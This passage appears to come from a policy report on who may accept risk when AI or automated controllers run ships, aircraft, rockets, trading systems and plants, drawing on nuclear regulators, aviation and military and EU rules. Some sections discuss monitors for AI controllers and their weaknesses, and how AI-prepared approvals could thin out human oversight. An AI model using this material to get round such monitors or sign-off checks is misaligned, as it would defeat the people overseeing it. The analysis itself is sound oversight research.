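Good practice would normally help a controller weigh risk against cost. At sea, international collision regulations already require a safe speed for the visibility and traffic, so a controller could not ignore them to avoid a £60 delay. There is much less guidance for AI controllers themselves. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) noted that regulators had little relevant good practice to draw on, and in 2026 ONR still described such practice as "emerging" and untested by extensive use.

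Comparing the risks and costs directly is also difficult because, ONR warns, there is often little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives. Companies can't collect much of that data until they run the systems. ONR suggests that they start with strict controls and relax them where experience shows this is safe.

### Probabilities that are hard to check

Even a long safety record is weak evidence that a ship's collision risk is below 1 in a million per hour. To be 95 percent confident of that, the owner would need about 3 million hours without a collision, which would take one ship more than 340 years of continuous sailing. A hundred identical ships could do it in under four years, but only if the software and the sailing conditions stayed much the same.

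Splitting the risk into parts makes some of it easier to check. In the fog example, the ship meets a vessel on a collision course every 100 hours, so the owner could soon tell whether that figure was roughly right. But at full speed the ship fails to avoid only one such vessel in 4,000, or about one in 46 years of sailing. The estimate of how much slowing down helps depends mainly on that failure rate. Near misses and simulations provide more data, although someone has to judge how well they represent real collisions.

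A model can also leave out causes of accidents. Geisslinger and colleagues counted only uncertainty about how other road users would move. If the car's cameras fail to detect a cyclist, the planner assigns no risk to hitting that cyclist, however well it weighs the other risks.

The decision could also flip back and forth when the estimated risk reduction is close to the threshold. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, warns that AI outputs can be sensitive to noise and may oscillate. With a factor of 3, the ship should slow down when doing so cuts the risk by at least 1 in a million. If the estimate wavered between 0.9 and 1.1 in a million, the ship would keep changing speed. Engineers could prevent this by making the ship slow down at 1.1 and speed up again only at 0.8, but choosing those thresholds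 would be another small decision about how much risk to accept.

### Conditions unlike the training data

Machine learning usually works best on situations that were common in its training data. Accidents and equipment failures are rare, so a model may perform worst when people most need it. Adelard suggests adding examples of dangerous events, such as leaks, to the training data. This can help a model recognise a leak, but it can also make leaks look more common than they are, so the model may overestimate their probability unless engineers correct for it.

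It would help if an AI system could reliably indicate when its output was uncertain. Many models produce a confidence value, but Adelard says that nobody should treat it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. A confidence value of 99.9 percent that the channel is clear does not mean that the channel is blocked in one of every thousand such cases. A controller that used this figure in the £30 calculation could get a badly wrong result even if its arithmetic was correct.

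Engineers are also developing software to detect inputs unlike the training data. Adelard advises against relying heavily on it at present, partly because it learns what is normal from the same data. If that data contained no fishing fleets in fog, the software might not recognise one as unusual.

### What the nuclear regulators have examined

ONR has explored some of these problems through regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use of AI before anyone seeks approval for it. It ran the first with the Environment Agency, using a £170,950 government grant. ONR's *End of project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023) lists the two applications as a robotically operated glovebox (a sealed box for handling hazardous material) and the use of AI to support and challenge claims about structural integrity.

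Of the two, the glovebox is closer to a controller that makes its own choices. According to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, the aim was to use AI in real time to help robots operate safely in confined spaces. ONR's 2026 report quotes the pilot's findings, which include recommendations to monitor AI systems for gradual changes in behaviour that might defeat other safety measures, and to have operators who know the system's limits well enough to keep decisions cautious when its output is uncertain.

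The second sandbox covered image analysis and classification (ONR, 2026). In one application, an AI system would inspect radiographs of welds and a human radiographer would check only a sample of its decisions. The target is to detect 90 percent of the defects that need action, at a 95 percent confidence level. Making the system more sensitive would catch more defects but also cause more unnecessary rework. Whoever sets the sensitivity therefore weighs risk against cost at design time, and the system applies that choice to each weld.

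The other application was nuclear waste, where one proposed system would identify particular items for sorting. It currently detects about 80 percent of them. The existing manual process sends no items to the wrong category, and the developers want to match that record while working faster. A separate, non-AI gamma detector would check the radioactivity of the items the system picks out.

ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position. Neither application involved AI controlling a plant, so the finding is little evidence about that use. An international sandbox run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency did not involve AI control of a plant either. *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a system that monitors plant data in real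 time for anomalies.

### Limited control and simple monitors

Adelard distinguishes "limited control", in which an AI system might adjust one setting up to a fixed limit while an operator can intervene, from "full autonomy", in which it plans complex actions across several connected systems. A ship's controller that only adjusted speed within a narrow range would have limited control. Johansen and Utne's controller can also change the machinery and control mode, which would put it closer to full autonomy.

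Adelard recommends developing ways to assure the safety of limited control before attempting full autonomy. For now, it expects fully autonomous AI to be suitable only where it has no safety significance or where external constraints keep its behaviour safe. It concludes that an AI component cannot currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software. Unless the AI removes larger risks than it adds, the safety case must therefore depend mainly on the surrounding system, which must tolerate the AI's failures or catch them in time.

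Adelard describes three kinds of automatic monitor. An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the range the AI was designed for. A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the AI, but usually depends on the AI's own outputs and so shares its weaknesses. A behaviour monitor checks what the AI is about to do against fixed limits.

A behaviour monitor on the ship could enforce a maximum of 8 knots whenever visibility fell below half a mile. Conventional software can apply this rule without estimating a collision probability or putting a price on a life. The monitor would still need a working visibility sensor, and a strict limit would cause delays when a higher speed would have been safe. Adelard points out that limits alone do not justify using AI, because even a random number generator would be safe if all its possible outputs were safe. The owner would still have to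 show that the AI was better than a simpler controller.

ONR now views this approach somewhat more favourably. In summarising the commissioned research, it acknowledges that researchers have not found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But it sees signs that careful system design may make an adequate safety case possible for some applications, particularly when companies combine AI with other technologies.

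The monitor's limits also determine how much risk acceptance the owner has delegated to the AI. If every speed below the limit is acceptably safe, the people who set the limit have accepted the risk, and the AI is mainly choosing how to save time and fuel. If some permitted speeds are dangerous in certain conditions, the danger to the crew depends on the AI's estimates and on the disproportion factor someone gave it.

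## When is a decision too fast for a person?

A ship's crew can usually override a speed controller before anything serious happens. Two airliners on a collision course leave much less time, and cases like theirs supply the main argument for letting machines accept risk. It runs as follows:

1. Some emergencies require a choice before any person can make one.
2. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it carries a risk of its own.
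3. A machine that weighs the facts of the moment does better than any default fixed in advance.
4. The machine should therefore decide.

Aviation, spaceflight and finance already use machines in this way, so there is some evidence for testing each premise.

### Two aircraft on a collision course

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If it predicts a collision, it issues a "resolution advisory" telling the pilots to climb, descend or level off. According to a safety letter from the FAA (2022), the American aviation regulator, the advisory comes between 15 and 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. TCAS allows the pilots five seconds to respond, so they have time to fly the manoeuvre but hardly any to work out which one is right.

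In practice, TCAS selects the manoeuvre and the pilots carry it out. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* legally requires pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows the danger of not following one. TCAS told one crew to climb, but they descended on a controller's instruction and hit an aircraft whose crew was following TCAS.

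TCAS uses rules of thumb that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of numerical penalties. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how engineers produce this table. Engineers divide the possible positions and speeds of two aircraft into as many as 10 million states. They assign a large penalty to a near-collision, and small penalties to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision, calculating the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each state. In flight, ACAS X estimates once a second which states the aircraft may be in, averages the penalties across them, and picks the option with the lowest average penalty.

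Suppose the designers assign a penalty of 10,000 to a near-collision and 10 to an advisory. If an advisory would cut the chance of a near-collision from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, the expected penalty is 20 for staying silent and 12 for issuing the advisory (10 for the interruption and 2 for the remaining risk), so the system alerts the pilots. If the designers had set the penalty for an advisory at 30, the system would have stayed silent. The ratio between the two penalties works much like the disproportion factor in British safety law, since it determines how much disruption a given reduction in risk is worth.

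*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers spent 15 months tuning those costs, repeatedly simulating and adjusting the system. The balance had to satisfy regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations. Standards committees publish the resulting logic as computer code.

TCAS has a good safety record, though much of the evidence comes from simulation. Katz and colleagues report estimates that it reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots respond. Actual collisions involving passenger jets have fallen nearly a hundredfold per flight hour since 1970, to about one in 650 million hours, but better air traffic control and training also contributed to that decline.

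Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47 percent and alerts by 40 percent compared with TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) later estimated a smaller benefit of about 20 percent fewer near-collisions. Weighing probabilities seems to work better than the older rules. The exception in the 2012 tests was aircraft approaching parallel runways, where ACAS X issued over a third more advisories than TCAS because its designers had not modelled those approaches.

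The time a person has to decide also depends on equipment. In January 2025 a regional jet collided with an army helicopter over Washington. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) found that the jet's collision avoidance system warned its crew of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It didn't tell them how to avoid it, because its designers had disabled such instructions below 900 feet during descent. In an NTSB simulation, equipment that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft would have warned the crew 59 seconds before the collision. So an emergency may be too fast for a person partly because someone chose cheaper or older sensors.

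The accident also supports the complaint that fixed defaults can fail. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether the altitude limits in ACAS X could safely be lower, but it did not propose giving the system discretion to ignore its limits.

### A fighter diving at the ground

A fighter pilot who loses consciousness in a hard turn can't follow advice, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls. It compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain and pulls up at the last instant.

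Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, describes how Auto GCAS saved an unresponsive student in an F-16. The instructor called for a recovery as the student passed 12,320 feet, and again two seconds later at 10,800 feet. The instructor was making a third call when the system acted at 8,760 feet. By then the aircraft was losing about 1,000 feet a second, so it was less than nine seconds from hitting the ground.

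Pulling up earlier would add a safety margin but interrupt legitimate low flying. The designers settled this trade-off with a requirement, quoted by the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, that the system activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 deaths, and the laboratory believes the system can prevent 98 percent of those crashes. Both organisations helped build the system, and their rescue counts leave out any needless pull-ups. Even so, these rescues are probably the clearest support for the argument from speed, because the pilot was unable to decide, doing nothing meant near-certain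 death, and hardly anyone would dispute what the machine should have done.

### A rocket off course

If a rocket veers towards a populated area, the launch operator may have to destroy it. A safety officer used to make that decision. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, the time needed to send the command left the officer only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, and a mistake could destroy a rocket unnecessarily. Since 2025, rockets launching from US federal sites have had to carry an autonomous unit that makes the decision.

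The trade-off is between losing the rocket and endangering people below, and the US government sets numerical limits on that danger. The federal regulation *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (eCFR) allows a launch only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 0.0001, or one per 10,000 launches. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed 1 in a million per launch. The operator turns these criteria into limits on the rocket's flight, and a mission director gives final approval. After liftoff, the unit must end the flight if valid data show that the rocket has crossed a limit.

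Destroying a rocket can be dangerous. Suppose a failing rocket is passing over an island. Destroying it immediately would drop debris on a town and cause 0.02 expected casualties, while waiting four seconds, until it is over open sea, would reduce that to 0.005. In this case, a rule to destroy any failing rocket at once would quadruple the danger. The regulations therefore require operators to set limits that avoid aborts that would increase the collective risk compared with continued flight. The operator's engineers have to compare the two dangers before launch, so the unit doesn't have to do it during flight.

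All these figures are limits on calculated risk. They do not measure how often autonomous units have made the right choice in flight, so the evidence of performance is weaker for these units than for aircraft.

### An order on its way to the market

Automated trading leaves even less time. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits before they reach the market. Lowering a limit reduces the possible losses but blocks more legitimate trades. The SEC leaves each broker to choose appropriate limits, and the broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

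The rule was in force on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost control of its trading software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, which left an obsolete program in place there. Customer orders with a setting meant for the new code activated the old program when they reached that server. The program kept sending orders without checking whether it had already filled the customer orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion and lost over $460 million.

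Knight's staff made things worse when they intervened. The company had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so they tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so incoming orders activated the obsolete program on those servers too.

A machine could have contained the damage without good judgement. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where many of the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic cut-off at that figure would have helped more than a sophisticated program deciding how much loss was tolerable.

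People also had about an hour and a half to act before the emergency began. Knight's computers started sending emails about the error at about 8:01 that morning and sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. The emergency required a decision within seconds only because people had missed this earlier opportunity.

### Who had already decided

In each of these cases, people had set the criterion in advance, and the machine applied it or, at Knight, should have applied it. This weakens the argument that a machine should decide because no person can act in time. An onboard computer can act within 2.5 seconds more reliably than any person, but regulators and engineers can take years to decide when it should destroy a rocket.

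ACAS X comes closest to judging a case, since it uses the latest data to compare the expected outcomes of several actions. But it is still a very detailed fixed rule, because its table is complete before takeoff and the same estimates always lead to the same advice. Its success against TCAS is evidence that detailed rules can beat cruder ones, but that is too weak to support the argument from speed.

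When another aircraft is at almost the same altitude, ACAS X sometimes delays its advice until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. This behaviour emerged from the calculation of the table, not from a rule anyone wrote, and according to Kochenderfer and colleagues it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. They could plot the behaviour, understand the reason for it and test it before anyone relied on it. People can therefore accept the risk of a system without foreseeing its every response, provided they can examine those responses well enough beforehand.

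### What changes with a learned system

Engineers can also train a neural network to avoid collisions by rewarding it for good outcomes in simulation, an approach that *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) explores. People can still set the criterion by choosing the rewards, but it is harder to confirm that the network has learned to follow it. Katz and colleagues warn that such techniques are often brittle. Researchers can prove that a network has certain properties, such as always recommending a climb when another aircraft is directly below in level flight, but each proof covers only the property they thought to check.

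A general-purpose AI model presents a further difficulty because its instructions may not specify how bad each outcome would be. Suppose an airline told a model to "avoid collisions without disturbing the pilots unnecessarily". One model might interrupt the pilots to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a near-collision, while another might wait until the chance was 1 in 100. Both would be following the instruction, but each would have used its own default for what the criterion left out, as the model in Alhazmi's chemical plant did.

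Testing could reveal the model's implicit trade-off, which its owners could then approve or correct. That would restore most of the pattern found in the older systems. However, tests on familiar encounters might not predict the model's behaviour in an unfamiliar one, where its discretion would matter most. A model that reasons for half a minute before acting might also be too slow, so the need for speed favours a table that a computer can read in a fraction of a second.

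In *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*, Johnsson (2026) reports that Democrats on the House transportation committee want Congress's audit office to review how the FAA assessed the tool's risks. They are concerned about the decision to introduce the tool, which the agency had far more than 20 seconds to make.

### Fast machines can set each other off

A machine may respond sensibly to its inputs and still contribute to a disaster if other machines are responding to its actions. The best-known example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the regulators' account, summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a program was selling futures contracts, which track the value of a share index, at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within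 fractions of a second, bought the contracts for nine minutes and then began selling too. Their trades increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

The program's rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant the market could absorb more sales. But if the traders' computers passed 100,000 contracts among themselves in a minute, the program would sell 9,000 in the next, even if no new buyer had appeared. Giving each program more discretion would not necessarily have helped, because a program able to respond to collapsing prices might reasonably have sold sooner.

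Aircraft collision avoidance systems use a fixed rule to coordinate their decisions. When two equipped aircraft meet, the one with the lower identification number chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The second aircraft must then choose a compatible manoeuvre. This works because every manufacturer follows the same standard, and because most encounters involve only two aircraft. AI controllers from competing companies would need a similar agreement before their first emergency, and an agreement for a market with thousands of participants would be much harder to write.

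### Speed as a choice

Gravity limits how long anyone has to act in a falling aircraft. Computerized trading is fast largely because traders compete to trade first. It would be odd for an industry to make its decisions too fast for people and then cite that speed as a reason to remove people from them.

A broker that slows down alone might lose business to faster rivals, but an exchange or regulator can slow everyone at once. During the flash crash, an automatic control paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return and started the recovery. CME has a stake in that account, but the SEC also favoured pauses and approved a five-minute halt in any affected stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010). These controls have to be automatic because trading is fast, but they give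 people time to make the next decision.

The same reasoning suggests a broader objection to the argument from speed, namely that a machine should stop when the right action is unclear. Where stopping is safe, a fixed rule to stop is enough, and nobody needs to delegate a judgement about how much risk to run. A trading firm can usually disconnect its software at a tolerable cost, but a market-wide halt traps investors who urgently need to sell.

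Many systems have no safe way to stop. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, shutting down a chemical plant can be dangerous, and destroying a rocket over a town may be worse than letting it continue. Designers can still reduce the number of urgent choices by fitting better sensors, keeping vehicles further apart or making them travel more slowly. They can also look for possible emergencies in advance. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes software that searches simulations for the most likely ways a collision avoidance system could fail, so that engineers can decide how the system should respond to them before it flies.

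The search will miss some emergencies. If one arises with no safe stop, no applicable rule and no time to consult anyone, a machine with discretion might well do better than a default designed for a different situation. The records of these four systems offer little evidence either way, because their designers gave them almost no discretion.

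## Who may accept risk under today's safety rules?

People set the criteria for collision avoidance systems and rocket destruct units long before takeoff. In many dangerous fields, the rules also specify which people may accept a risk. To compare these rules, it helps to ask who accepts the risk, whether that person may delegate the decision, and whether the delegate could be a machine.

| Rules | Who accepts? | May they delegate? | To a machine? |
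|---|---|---|---|
| US military system safety | An official whose rank depends on the size of the risk | Sometimes, to a lower office | Not addressed, but all the named authorities are office-holders |
| US federal information security | A senior official who signs for each system | Everything except the decision and the signature | No, because only government personnel may hold the role |
| British health and safety law | The employer or other duty holder | The work, but not the duty | Not prohibited, but the duty holder stays liable |
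| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Not named, though the AI's provider must ensure that the risk is acceptable | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Most of these rules predate AI systems that can judge a case, so when a rule does not mention machines, its drafters probably did not mean to let a machine accept risk.

### Rank and risk in the US military

The US military has the most detailed rules. Under its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers assign each hazard a severity category and a probability level, and a table converts the pair into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. Estimating the probability may be difficult, but a computer could easily do the rest.

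The level of a risk determines who must accept it. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) assigns high risks to the component acquisition executive, who heads weapons buying for a service such as the Air Force. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of weapons programs, and medium and low risks go to each program's manager. These officials must accept a known risk before it can endanger people, equipment or the environment.

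Before an official accepts a high or serious risk, a representative of the equipment's users must formally agree. Forbes (2014) says in *ESOH Risk Assessment and Acceptance*, a briefing from Air Force headquarters, that this is because the users will face the danger and the officials buying the equipment will not. The representative holds a rank equal to the accepting official's, which makes refusing easier. But the representative is a command or agency, so the crew may have no say.

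Officials used to accept only residual risk, usually just before or after equipment entered service. By then they had little choice but to accept it, and test crews had already faced the danger. The department changed the policy in 2007 after fatal accidents, some in test aircraft that lacked planned precautions. The standard no longer uses the term "residual risk", and an acceptance should now cover a specified period.

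According to a briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, the standard defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further precautions. This definition contains no test of whether the official was right, whereas a British court can find that a company accepted too much risk. Even an AI system that perfectly predicted every official's decision could not make a risk acceptable under the standard, because only the official's willingness does that.

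The passage that names the acceptance authorities does not mention delegation, but the services have practised it. An older U.S. Army regulation, *AR 385-16*, let the Army's acquisition executive delegate the authority to accept risks to an assistant secretary. The U.S. Air Force's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) includes local rules for the Arnold test complex, under which the commander accepts high risks, group or division heads accept serious ones, and squadron heads accept the rest. In each case the authority passes to another person in a senior post.

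AI appears in the standard as a source of danger. According to the reference site AcqNotes, engineers must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons as part of the ordinary safety process. Officials then decide whether to accept the risk from the AI.

### New titles and an old standard

The Pentagon is reorganising the offices that accept risk. In July 2026 all the Air Force's program executive officers became "portfolio acquisition executives", according to *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) by AFACPO, an Air Force acquisition office. AFACPO treats the two titles as synonymous in its process guide, so the new executives presumably inherit the authority to accept serious safety risks.

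Officials want these executives to move faster. Army Times' *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (2025) quotes an undersecretary calling for a shift from compliance to "calculated risk-taking". The remark was about delivering systems on time. In the military, managers only have to report risks to cost and schedule, but someone must formally accept risks to safety. Still, an executive under pressure to deliver quickly has more reason to accept a safety risk, which makes the users' agreement more important.

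The reform also concentrates responsibility. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calling each executive "the single accountable official". An executive could use AI to analyse risks, but letting AI decide whether to accept them would defeat much of the purpose of making one person accountable.

A new version of the safety standard could address the question directly. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the group recommended it and a senior council approved. The Pentagon's AI office has a place in the group. The successor does not appear to have been published yet, since the Arnold rules, dated May 2026, still rely on MIL-STD-882E with its only change. The department issued that change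 in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm.

### When a fleet needs a signature

Requiring acceptance before exposure works well for equipment in development, but it causes trouble when engineers find a new danger in aircraft that are already flying. Forbes (2015), in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, calls this "an impossible situation". If the new risk is high, the Air Force must either get the acquisition executive to accept it instantly or ground the whole fleet until the executive does.

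In September 2015 the Air Force adopted a procedure for accepting risk temporarily. The program manager must notify the acquisition executive and the commander representing the users within 24 hours. Unless one of them objects, the notice automatically creates an interim acceptance, which typically lasts several days. During that time the manager warns the units flying the aircraft, looks for quick precautions and prepares a fuller request. If nothing more can reduce the risk, the two officials may eventually accept it for the rest of the fleet's life.

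Suppose engineers discover a crack that gives each aircraft a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing per flight hour. If the fleet flies 200 hours a day, a five-day interim acceptance covers 1,000 flight hours, with a roughly 1 in 100 chance of losing an aircraft. An executive who reads the notice and chooses not to object has arguably accepted that risk. If the executive never opens it, only the people who wrote the policy have accepted any risk, and they did not know about the crack.

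This is probably the closest the military rules come to automatic risk acceptance. The policy relies on a program manager to identify the risk and does not provide for software doing so. But if software detected the crack, calculated the risk level and sent the notice, the fleet would keep flying without any person having judged the case. The policy also shows that even strict signature requirements may need a default for when nobody has signed, and that a high risk can be accepted by default.

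The program manager and acquisition executive can only recommend grounding aircraft. If either the executive or the users' representative refuses to accept a high risk, the commander of each force that flies the aircraft decides whether to ground that force's share of the fleet or accept the risk and keep flying. Commanders may also accept the operational risks of a mission without consulting the acquisition officials.

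### The authorizing official

US federal agencies have separate rules for the risks of running software, such as a breach that exposes personal data. Before an agency uses a system, a senior "authorizing official" must sign an authorization to operate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out this process in its guide SP 800-37, under which only the authorizing official can accept the security and privacy risk.

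NIST allows an authorizing official to appoint a representative to coordinate the work, review the evidence and prepare the documents. The official can delegate everything except making the authorization decision and signing for it, which NIST equates with accepting the risk.

NIST allows only government personnel to be authorizing officials. This rules out software, but also contractors, many of whom know more about computer security than the official does. NIST therefore can't be reserving the decision for whoever would make it best. Even if an AI system were shown to judge security risks better than officials do, that would not by itself be a reason to let it make the decision.

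AFACPO's draft guide, *Cybersecurity Assessment and Authorization*, lists events that restart the authorization process, including the expiry of an authorization and any modification that affects the system's security risk. AI systems that change often could therefore need frequent new signatures.

### Does AI prepare the authorization or make it?

The Pentagon has been trying to speed up these authorizations. In April 2025 its chief information office launched the Software Fast Track, a plan for approving software using security evidence from suppliers and outside assessors. The founding memo called for the federal government to lead risk determinations.

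Katie Arrington, then acting chief information officer, went further that month. She told an industry audience that AI tools would review suppliers' data instead of a human, and that software meeting the requirements would receive a provisional authorization. If that authorization were automatic, the AI's review would decide which software received it. Depending on the requirements, the AI might only apply a rule, such as checking that a supplier has listed every component, or it might have to use discretion, such as deciding whether a known weakness matters in a particular system.

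The pilots that followed in 2026 seem more modest. According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, the department is testing AI agents on parts of the software approval process, which can take up to two years. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks and spare people from typing "massive pages of documents every time". In the article, he doesn't describe an AI agent granting an authorization.

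On the public evidence, AI prepares the decision and an official still makes it. But faster preparation could weaken the official's role. An official who works 2,000 hours a year and signs 20 authorizations has up to 100 hours for each. If AI sped up preparation enough to produce 1,000 requests a year, the official would have at most two hours for each. An official who relied on a second AI system to summarise the first system's work might legally accept a risk while knowing little about it.

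### A duty that nobody can transfer

British safety law does not require any particular person to sign off on a risk. An employer may arrange the work as it likes, but it cannot transfer its safety duty to whoever does the work.

The leading case, *R v Associated Octel* (1996), also involved a chemical plant. A contractor's employee was repairing the lining of a tank during the plant's annual shutdown when solvent vapour ignited and burned him badly. Octel argued that only the contractor had controlled how he did the job. The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction. Maintaining the plant was part of Octel's business, so Octel had to take reasonably practicable steps to protect the man even though he worked for someone else. A company that failed to set safety conditions for a contractor could not then excuse itself by saying it had no control.

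An AI controller running the plant would be part of the company's business too. In a statement on its plans for 2026/27, HSE confirms that the 1974 Act applies "regardless of the technology being used", and that employers must assess and control the risks of any AI that affects workplace safety. The statement does not discuss whether a duty could pass to a machine. But under *Octel*, hiring a contractor does not relieve the company of its duty, even though the contractor is a legal person with its own safety duties and a court can punish it for breaching them. Buying software is even less likely to relieve the company of that duty.

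The British rules are therefore more permissive than the American ones in one respect. A company may let an AI system judge whether to keep a plant running with a failed sensor, unless a licence condition or other specific rule prevents it. If prosecuted, the company would have to justify how it chose, tested and limited the system.

More specific rules may follow, as HSE plans to publish guidance on how safety law applies to AI. It is also investigating "cognitive offloading" among staff in high-hazard industries, which means relying on a machine to do their thinking. The findings could affect how much credit a company gets for having an operator approve the AI's choices.

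### "Judged acceptable" by whom?

The European Union's AI Act regulates the sale and use of AI systems. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment, but the company that wants to sell the system will often make it, since most providers certify their own compliance.

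The standard for that judgement was contested while the Act was being drafted. The European Commission's first version required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable, because a provider can always add one more precaution and needs some reason to stop.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino's evidence came from medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to ALARP, and a later edition left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then said they were unsure when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised companies to put their cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite only a trade article for that advice,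 so it is unclear how many companies followed it. But a rule that ignores cost gives companies a reason to hide that they considered it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, as in the law of negligence. It weighs how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Limiting every car to 5 km/h would prevent many deaths, but nobody considers it reasonable. Where the answer was uncertain, they wanted providers to favour caution, and they suggested ALARP as a possible compromise.

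They also took seriously an objection to their own proposal. Even judges find it hard to weigh rights against costs, and a technology company is less qualified to do so and has a financial interest in the answer. They proposed that regulators provide guidance and that the people affected have a say. Without that, they argued, technical standards bodies would make the same value judgements, and those bodies consist mostly of industry insiders and have little experience of human rights.

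The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". That phrase comes from the European Parliament's draft, but the Act dropped the Parliament's requirement that the risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Another paragraph limits the duty to risks that design or information can reasonably mitigate. Providers can therefore argue that reasonableness matters, although the Act never explains how to weigh the cost of a precaution.

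A controller could not use "technically feasible" as its criterion during operation. A ship in fog can nearly always reduce its collision risk by slowing down, so a controller that followed the phrase literally would stop, which may be dangerous in a busy channel. Article 9 avoids this problem because it applies to how the provider manages the whole system, but for the same reason it offers little guidance on how much risk the system may accept in a particular case. Article 14 separately requires human oversight.

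The Act originally scheduled these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Accepting the risk of the delegate

Someone has to approve an AI controller before it can judge any risks, and that approval is itself a risk acceptance because the controller may sometimes judge badly. Van Lier and colleagues do not put it this way, but their account of learning robots supports this. They treat the chance that a robot will act against human values, despite every safeguard, as a residual risk. They argue that people should tolerate it only if there are credible limits to the harm, a public justification for running the risk, and a way to revise the judgement later.

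Under the American system of ranks, a program manager may accept only medium and low risks. A manager who approved an AI system that can accept serious risks would give it more authority than the manager has. To prevent this, the approval would have to come from an official entitled to accept the largest risk the system might accept.

The official approving an AI system would also need to know how many decisions the system would make. If it makes 10,000 decisions a year and each carries a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, the chance of a death is about 1 in 1,000 a year. At 100,000 decisions a year, the chance is about 1 in 100. Under the Arnold test complex's rules, a hazard's probability is meaningless without a period of exposure.

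The approval also needs a time limit. Under the military standard, officials must decide again whether to accept a risk if experience shows it is higher than they thought. A software update could raise the risk, and so could what the system learns on the job. Van Lier and colleagues suggest introducing robots gradually, first in organisations that can supervise them closely, and reassessing the risk at each step.

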